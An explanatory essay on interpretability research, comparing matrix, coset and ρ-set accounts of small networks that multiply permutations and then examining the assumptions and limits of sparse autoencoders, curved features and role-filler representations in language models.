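Three teams analysed the same kind of small network, one that multiplies permutations, and explained it in three different ways. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces permutations with matrices, and concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) saw that the network's units sort permutations into sets called cosets, and argued that the network works out which of these sets contain the answer. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and turned their explanation into a program that proves how accurate a network is.

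### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of items. Five items have 120 permutations, which together form the group S5. The product xy of two permutations means applying y first and then x, and unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, suppose x swaps the items in positions 1 and 2, while y moves the item in position 1 to position 2, the item in 2 to 3, and the item in 3 to 1. Then xy leaves the item in position 1 where it was and swaps the items in 2 and 3, but yx leaves the item in position 2 where it was and swaps the items in 1 and 3.

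A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products all stay within the set. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five items leave the item in position 1 in place, and so does the product of any two of them. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup. The subgroup in the example has five cosets of 24 permutations each. If the multiplying permutation acts last, each coset contains all the permutations that move the item in position 1 to a particular position. If it acts first, each coset contains all the permutations that move the item in a particular position to position 1.

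A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every permutation x, so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. The sign representation assigns the number 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. A larger representation uses 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. Rearranging a list never changes its total, so this representation splits into a trivial part, for the total, and a four-dimensional part, for lists that sum to zero. The four-dimensional part, called the standard representation, is irreducible, meaning it can't be split further. Multiplying each of its matrices by the permutation's sign gives the sign-standard representation, which is also four-dimensional.

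S5 has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their matrices have 1² + 1² + 4² + 4² + 5² + 5² + 6² = 120 entries in total, which form a basis for lists of 120 numbers, one per permutation. As with Fourier series, any such list can be written as a combination of basis elements, so writing a network's weights this way is informative only if it takes few of them.

### The network

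The network takes x and y as inputs and gives each possible answer z a score:

score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit i has three lists of 120 numbers: lᵢ for the first input, rᵢ for the second and uᵢ for the answers. Some versions also add a constant to each answer's score. The networks for S5 had 128 hidden units. Chughtai and colleagues trained their network on 40% of the 14,400 possible input pairs. Like networks trained on modular addition, it showed grokking.

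### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and that its hidden units multiply these to get ρ(xy). The output then scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. If z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of items that xy and z move to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The trigonometric account of modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

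Only 17 of the 120 basis functions, those from the sign and standard representations, explained almost all the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights. Of the 128 units, 119 followed the standard representation, 7 followed the sign, and 2 never fired. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the units' activity that followed the standard ρ(xy), the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 a network would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that followed ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately made no difference.

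They also recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden units with an error below 10⁻⁸, which confirms that all 16 entries of ρ(xy) are present in the activity, but not that the network multiplies matrices to produce them. They had first projected the activity onto those 16 entries, so each unit's remaining activity was by construction a weighted sum of them. With 119 sufficiently varied sums, an analyst can always solve for 16 unknowns.

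The main gap in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was how the network multiplies. Multiplication is easy for the sign representation, because s(x) · s(y) = 1 − |s(x) − s(y)|, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. They could read this calculation directly from the weights, and all three teams agree on it. Chughtai's team expected the standard representation to work similarly but didn't find out how. Only 11% of the variance in the standard units followed ρ(xy), while 77% followed ρ(x) or ρ(y) alone.

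They had also seen a sign of the rival explanation. When they plotted the input weights in two dimensions, the permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-member subgroup. The plotting method is partly random, and in an appendix they wrote that it was hard to say whether the pattern meant anything.

### The case for cosets

Stander and colleagues also noticed at first that their units concentrated on single representations. Then they plotted a histogram of one unit's inputs and saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. They compared every unit with all 156 subgroups of S5, dividing the variance within cosets by the unit's overall variance. Across 128 networks for permutations of five items and 100 for permutations of six, more than 99.2% of units had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and for the vast majority it was below 10⁻⁶. Searching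 so many subgroups would produce some loose matches by chance, but not matches this close.

Suppose such a unit tracks whether xy moves the item in position 2 to position 4. The permutation y moves the item in position 2 to some position p, and x moves the item in some position q to position 4. If p and q are the same, xy moves the item from 2 to 4. The unit has a number for each of the five positions, and it subtracts the number for p from the number for q. In an idealised example from Stander and colleagues, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

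The two places have 25 possible combinations. The unit's input is zero for the 5 in which they match, positive for 10 and negative for 10. The ReLU turns the negative inputs into zero, so the unit fires only for the 10 combinations with positive input. If it fires, xy doesn't move the item from 2 to 4, and if it is silent, there is a one in three chance that xy does. A second unit with all the signs reversed fires for the 10 combinations that gave the first unit a negative input. A set of units that covers all 25 pairs of positions can identify any permutation.

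Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this explanation equally well. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can contain only certain representations, so units that track cosets will also look simple to an analyst who uses representations. The scores can't distinguish the explanations either, because a network that counts how many of these cosets contain both xy and z is counting the items that both permutations move to the same place, and that count is exactly the trace plus one. The same weights are important under both explanations, so removing them harms the network whichever is right.

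They found no evidence of matrices or matrix multiplication in their own networks, except for the sign representation. They also found that the output weights of two units that tracked the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those of units that tracked different cosets of the same type had a correlation of about zero. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this pattern.

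Removing the units that matched no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for S5 and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. With the strictest threshold, the median network lost 42 units and still got every answer right, although many other networks failed.

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks to test whether the units track cosets. A unit that has to detect whether its input is zero would work better without the ReLU, which also returns zero for every negative input. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. They considered this strong support for the coset explanation, because the matrix explanation doesn't predict it.

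### Vectors that the matrices only permute

Wu and colleagues accepted both teams' observations of single units but thought neither had explained how the units work together. The coset explanation, for instance, doesn't specify which five numbers a unit should use or how they should relate to other units' numbers.

Wu and colleagues base their explanation on ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that a representation only permutes. The six permutations of three items, for example, act on a plane as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. They can move most points to six different places, but they always move a corner to a corner, so the three corners form a ρ-set. For the permutations of four items, called S4, the corresponding shape is a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues extracted one directly from the weights of networks trained on S4. For five items, the shape has five corners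 and is four-dimensional.

Their formula for the part of the network that uses one representation is:

score(z) = −Σ [bᵀρ(z)b′] · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set, with at least one hidden unit for each pair. Every unit uses the same vector a. An expression such as bᵀρ(x)a means the dot product of b with the vector that ρ(x) produces from a. Each unit compares where x and y send two members of the set, measured along the direction a, and lowers the scores of some answers by the size of the mismatch.

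In the standard representation, a is simply a list of five numbers that sum to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the units are the coset units described above. Adding up all 25 of them gives:

score(z) = constant − Σⱼ ReLU(a[x⁻¹(z(j))] − a[y(j)]), with j running from 1 to 5

Here y moves the item in position j to position y(j), and the constant is the same for every answer. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹(z(j)) equals y(j) for every item, so all five differences are zero. If z is a wrong answer and the five numbers in a are all different, some differences aren't zero. The five differences still sum to zero, because each side goes through the same five numbers once. So at least one difference is positive, and the wrong answer gets a lower score.

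This argument fills the gap in both earlier explanations. It shows that the network finds the right product without multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, and that the coset units can work together because they share one list a. If each unit had its own five numbers, the differences might not sum to zero, and a wrong answer could tie with the right one.

The formula and the trace also score wrong answers differently. The trace gives the same score to every answer that differs from the right one by a single swap. With the list above, the formula subtracts 2 to 8 points for such an answer, depending on which items it swaps. Such differences could account for some of the 15% of the scores' variance that the traces left unexplained.

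For a single list of input weights, the new description is equivalent to the two older ones combined. Wu and colleagues proved that a list follows a ρ-set exactly when it uses only one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard representation uses only one representation but isn't constant on any cosets. A list that is constant on the cosets of one 8-member subgroup can mix four representations.

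### Why networks prefer one representation

The ρ-sets also helped with a puzzle Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Across 50 networks, the standard representation appeared much more often than the sign-standard one, even though both have four dimensions and the sign-standard one should perform better for the same total size of weights.

A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The standard representation permutes five vectors, so its circuit needs 5² = 25 units. In the sign-standard representation, odd permutations also reverse the direction of each vector, so the smallest set contains ten vectors and the circuit needs 100 units, which would take up most of a 128-unit network. The six-dimensional representation needs 400 units, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

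Wu and colleagues report that the order of set sizes matches the order of frequencies for all the representations. The match is less exact than that, because Chughtai and colleagues described the sign-standard representation and both five-dimensional ones as about equally common. One of the five-dimensional representations needs 144 units, so any 128-unit network that used it must have had an incomplete circuit or worked in some other way.

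### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy for it without trying every input. The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns that minimum as a percentage.

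The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 points and the differences could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must also choose the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the lead is greater than the largest possible reduction. A false explanation can't push this figure above the true accuracy, because the program checks everything against the real weights.

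The new explanation saves time because of a symmetry in the idealised network. The right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program needs to check only one pair. The program's work grows with the square of the number of permutations, while the work of running the network on every pair grows with the cube. For S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average and the exhaustive check took 2.20 seconds.

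Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the guarantees:

| Method | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | all 100 | 100% |
| Coset explanation | all 100 | 0% |
| ρ-set explanation | all 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-set explanation | the 55 without detected deviations | 91.7% |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found two common deviations among the failures. In some networks, the vector a varied from unit to unit, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Because the researchers found these deviations by examining networks with poor guarantees, 50.4% is a fairer summary of the explanation's success than 91.7%.

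Finding those failures was nevertheless the method's most useful result. All 100 networks had units that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so a researcher who checked only these two properties would have concluded that all the networks worked the same way. The failures were more common for some other groups. Wu and colleagues detected deviations in 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five items.

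They stress that a weak guarantee doesn't refute an explanation. To turn the coset explanation into a program, they had to assume the worst about everything it left unspecified, and some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Because the coset explanation doesn't mention the constants added to the scores, they also trained separate networks without them, but the guarantee was still 0%.

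The comparison of running times also leaves out the work of finding the explanation. An automated procedure assigned each unit to a representation and a ρ-set, and one step was so fragile that Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee. The guarantees are still valid, but 0.75 seconds is only the time spent checking. Their attempts to guarantee low loss, rather than high accuracy, gave no meaningful results.

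### The same interventions where no cosets exist

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions from the coset study on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the networks can't be using the coset mechanism that Stander and colleagues described. Every intervention nevertheless had an effect in the same direction:

| Change to the network | Permutations: accuracy and loss | Addition modulo 53: accuracy and loss |
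|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.071 |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1%, 4.8 | 3.9%, 4.2 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0%, 22 | 0%, 17 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.066 |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100%, 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.8%, 1.8 |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.2%, 0.78 |

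Exchanging the two inputs' weights ruins the network that multiplies permutations, but this doesn't confirm that the network treats the first and second permutations differently. The same exchange ruins a network that adds, even though a + b equals b + a, because each network learns its two sets of input weights separately.

The ρ-set formula explains the surprising effect of replacing the ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. The t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its units, because the five differences sum to zero. Only the |t|/2 terms contribute to the scores, so using |t| instead doubles every gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's. Doubling the gaps roughly squares a small loss. For addition, the square of 0.071 is 0.0050, close to the observed 0.0045. For permutations, the square of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ is 4 × 10⁻¹², and the observed loss was about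 a tenth of that.

If the absolute value had ruined the networks, that would have been strong evidence against the coset explanation. The correct prediction adds little support, because networks with another mechanism respond in the same way. Stander and colleagues had compared their prediction only with the matrix explanation, which didn't specify the multiplication step and so implied no prediction about the absolute value.

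### What training theory explains

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost always drives each unit to a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror-image partner if it has one. Training therefore produces the concentration that Chughtai and colleagues saw, just as it produces the waves in modular addition.

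The theorem also covers part of what Wu and colleagues found. In the standard representation, a unit's input weights could be any weighted sum of 16 matrix entries, with 16 independent coefficients. Training reduces these coefficients to products of the entries of two four-number vectors, giving the form bᵀρ(x)a. It also aligns the output weights with the two sets of input weights.

But the theorem doesn't establish that the matrices permute the vectors b, the property that makes units constant on cosets. It applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU and that train on the complete table of products. The cosets may therefore depend on the ReLU. He and colleagues' proof that the trained network gets every answer right covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For other groups, they relied on experiments.

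A construction by Marchetti and colleagues suggests why a network would solve the task without multiplying matrices. Their networks also use squares, but must output the exact contribution of each representation, not just give the right answer the highest score. Their construction uses 768 units for a four-dimensional representation, which is enough but may be more than necessary. The ReLU circuit needs only 25 units to pick the right answer.

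The two theories differ on which representations networks learn. Marchetti and colleagues proved that networks with starting weights close to zero favour representations with fewer dimensions. With two inputs, a one-dimensional representation has only a twofold advantage over a four-dimensional one, which could explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw no strict order. With five inputs, the advantage would be 16-fold. By contrast, He and colleagues found that networks trained on S4 learned representations with more dimensions more often. They attributed this to random starting weights of a fixed size, which contain more of these larger representations.

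The different starting weights could explain this disagreement. But neither theory distinguishes the standard representation from the sign-standard one, because both representations have four dimensions. The difference between 25 and 100 units is still the best available explanation for why networks learn the standard representation more often.

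## Sparse dictionaries and the shapes they assume

Researchers who studied networks that multiply permutations knew the task exactly, so they could guess which mathematics to try, but nobody has a list of everything a language model represents. Many researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features in a model's activations. This method has found features that nobody was looking for. But it always describes activations as sums of a few directions, and it produces plausible features even from an untrained network.

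### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x at one layer of a model and rebuilds them in two steps:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The first step, the encoder, computes a strength zᵢ for each of the m entries in a dictionary, and the function g sets most of these strengths to zero. The second step adds up the entries' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths. In a common version, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise this quantity over a large body of text:

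‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error, and the second penalizes activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 dictionary entries to describe layers of 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B model, with 80 to 320 entries active at a time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is nearly the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field applied to natural images, with activations in place of images. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best strengths for each input, while an autoencoder computes them in a single pass.

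The method assumes that each feature is a fixed direction, that only a few features are active at once, and that a feature can vary only in strength. These assumptions were attractive because they could explain why single units respond to unrelated concepts. A layer of 2,304 units has only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore store more features than it has units, as long as few are active together. Researchers call this superposition. Early autoencoders trained on small language models supported the idea, since their dictionaries included entries for DNA sequences and legal terms.

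Even if the assumptions hold, the method can merge features. Suppose two perpendicular features always appear together, each with strength 1. If dictionary entries have length one, using a separate entry for each feature gives a penalty of 2, while a single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method based only on rebuilding activations can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions.

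### Each encoder suits a different arrangement

Autoencoders differ mainly in the function g. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the common choices amount to projections, which replace the list Wx + b with the nearest list in some permitted set. ReLU permits only lists without negative numbers, so (3, −1, 2) becomes (3, 0, 2). TopK also permits at most k positive numbers, so with k = 1 the same list becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines two such projections to set every number below a learned threshold to zero.

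The permitted set determines which inputs can activate an entry. With ReLU or JumpReLU, these inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so an entry can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. With TopK, entries compete, so the inputs that activate an entry can form a more complicated region. This suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. But TopK uses the same number of entries for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

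Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data that broke each assumption. In a two-dimensional test, clusters far from the origin could be separated from the rest of the points by a straight line, but clusters closer in could not. They scored entries with F1, which is 1 when an entry responds to all of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

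The other test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. For the smallest cluster, it reached this level at k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU used more entries for the larger clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that responds to an input's distance from learned points instead of its position along learned directions. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and adapted well in the second. It also produced the most selective entries for a vision network's ten image classes. The artificial tests favour SpaDE because its designers built it for the two properties being tested. They do not call it the best choice in general. It relies on distance to separate concepts, and it sometimes splits one concept into several. All their tests used mutually exclusive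 concepts, but a sentence can be about law, in French and sarcastic at once.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out exactly what ReLU entries can separate. If a ring of points surrounds a cluster, no single entry can pick out the cluster, because no flat boundary has the whole cluster on one side and the whole ring on the other. Three entries can pick it out if the analyst counts only inputs that activate all three. But no number of entries can pick out the ring in this way, because any region they define that contains the ring also contains the cluster.

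### Days of the week on a circle

Some features appear to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be two independent features, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle could not, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

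To find such features, they grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then rebuilt the activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle when rebuilt from one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did the same when rebuilt from others. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on a statistical measure of irreducibility.

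A low reconstruction error can't tell an analyst whether a feature is a circle. If a dictionary covers a continuous circle with seven evenly spaced directions and uses only the nearest one each time, the average squared error is:

1/2 − sin(2π/7) / (4π/7) ≈ 0.065

The seven entries therefore explain about 94% of the circle's variance, and twelve would explain 98%. An autoencoder can reconstruct a circle well using entries that look like separate categories.

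Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday, changed the day's position on the circle, and replaced the layer's other activity with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The circle therefore carries the information about which day the question mentions. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the circles does not mean a model can calculate with them.

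A model may calculate with months without moving round the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually answered February. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem made it output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. The calculation used periods of 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than 12.

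The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

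Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would fill the gaps between days. Phrases expressing uncertainty, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", left the gaps empty because they moved the representation inwards along one day's spoke. In excerpts from web pages, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together, and seven separate clusters remained once the researchers subtracted this common shift. For weekdays, one direction per day may therefore describe the model at least as well as a continuous circle, although a list of directions leaves out the order of the days. Weekdays are an easy case for this argument because they are discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour would be a harder test.

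### A curve that counts characters

Character counts give better evidence of a curved feature that a model uses. In text with lines of fixed width, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It reports ten dictionary entries that each respond to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count rises. The paper compares the entries to place cells in the hippocampus.

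A linear fit to the activations explains 98.5% of the variance in character count, so an analyst who expected a single direction would have found one. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95% of their variance. The twisting could be one of PCA's phantom oscillations, so it is weak evidence about the model. Gurnee and colleagues' own simulation shows that similar ripples appear whenever many values share a few dimensions.

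The interventions are stronger evidence. Within the six dimensions alone, replacing the average activity for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

The curve also shows a step that is hard to see in a list of entries. The model compares the current count with the line's width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The two then match most strongly just before the line is full. A single direction can't rotate in this way. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten entries and the curve valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that describing the mechanism as many small interactions carries a "complexity tax".

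### Curves in pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (April 2026) asked in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* whether autoencoders usually represent such curves well. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries can rebuild all of it. It shatters the manifold if different entries represent different parts, and dilutes it if many overlapping entries represent it together without forming a compact group.

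They first mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions. Autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active entries. They then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of these autoencoders captured the manifolds compactly. They needed many more entries to rebuild a manifold than it had dimensions, which placed them in the diluted regime.

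Many of the entries for years responded to a year's last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to a decade. An analyst who saw only one of these entries could label it correctly and still not realise that it belonged to a representation of time.

Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, grouped dictionary entries poorly because entries that describe the same manifold often point in different directions. Statistics on which entries are often or rarely active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues also recovered a manifold nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they call this kind of recovery unreliable because some entries help describe several manifolds.

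### Different runs, different dictionaries

If an autoencoder found the features that a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the dictionary. Only 30% of entries were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. For dictionaries of about 33,000 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even after nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had appeared in no other run's dictionary.

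Some of the entries without a counterpart were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with an average of 0.72. The closest entry in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that researchers would consider real.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that runs disagree partly because they cut the same manifolds into different pieces. This explanation can't account for much disagreement about circles. If two runs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced directions, every direction in one run is within 26 degrees of a direction in the other. Their similarity is then at least 0.90, high enough to count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's test. The explanation is more plausible in higher dimensions. For example, two sets of four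 mutually perpendicular directions can span the same four-dimensional space even though no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 to any direction in the other.

The most frequently active entries tended to appear in every run, although some frequent entries appeared in only one. Shared entries also had more accurate descriptions on average. Runs of ReLU autoencoders shared more entries than runs of TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that runs shared over 90% of their entries. Runs shared more entries with longer training and fewer with larger dictionaries.

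### Good scores from random weights

Researchers often judge a dictionary by asking a language model to describe each entry, then testing whether the description predicts when the entry is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The test did give low scores, close to chance, when every word received fresh random activations each time it appeared.

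Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare. If activations are a sum of a few directions, multiplying them by a random matrix R gives:

R(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Rd₁) + z₂(Rd₂)

The directions change, but the same few strengths remain, and an autoencoder can find them again. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters most. Although the scores didn't show it, they found that entries from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider variety in later layers. They conclude only that a good average score can't prove that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model.

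Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstruction scores on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

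They also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version still left room for learning, because it only required each direction to keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. Training could therefore bring a direction to a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other, far above the 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. However, versions with completely fixed random parts were also competitive, so the usual scores can't establish that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

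### Results that depended on the features

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they have led researchers to mechanisms they could then confirm in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without a dictionary and made little progress. They didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the current count, or that it stores the width at line breaks. The dictionary entries showed them both. (They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers together.)

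After finding one part of the model that compares count with width, Gurnee and colleagues used the resulting account to predict, correctly, that there would be others with different offsets. They also noticed that some parts that track line breaks respond to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line breaking. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive were related to code.

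Autoencoders can also give more robust features than methods that use the right answers. Engels and colleagues compared a plane found by an autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral 7B with one fitted directly to weekday questions at the same layer. The fitted plane was slightly better for changing the model's answer at layer 8. At layer 6, it no longer worked, but the autoencoder's plane worked about as well as before. Elsewhere, strengthening a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge made a language model keep bringing up the bridge. These results are evidence for the particular features tested, but not for the thousands of other entries in the same dictionaries.

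### Roles and fillers

Adding up directions has another limitation, which no choice of encoder removes. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of one direction per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that models instead combine fillers, such as words, with roles, such as subject and object:

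E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size. If cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), then the summed table for "cats chase dogs" has ones on its main diagonal, and the one for "dogs chase cats" has ones on the other diagonal.

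McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of small networks and seven language models, then replaced the original representations with the fitted ones. The models' behaviour changed little. The researchers could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

A sparse dictionary could describe the same sentences with separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely because a model would need an entry for every combination. With 10,000 words and three roles, it would need 30,000 entries instead of 10,003 vectors. But a good fit doesn't show which description is correct, because if the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, W can assign any vector to each combination. The formula is then equivalent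 to the list of separate entries.

Testing new combinations of words and roles can distinguish between the two descriptions. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject. If each combination had its own entry, there would be no reason to expect this, since the entry for "scientist as subject" would have had no data. The result supports the idea that the models combine words and roles systematically, but the researchers chose the list of roles themselves. To find out whether the models use those roles, the researchers would need to compare their list with other ways of dividing up a sentence, using the same unseen combinations.

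## How to test whether a mechanism was found or imposed

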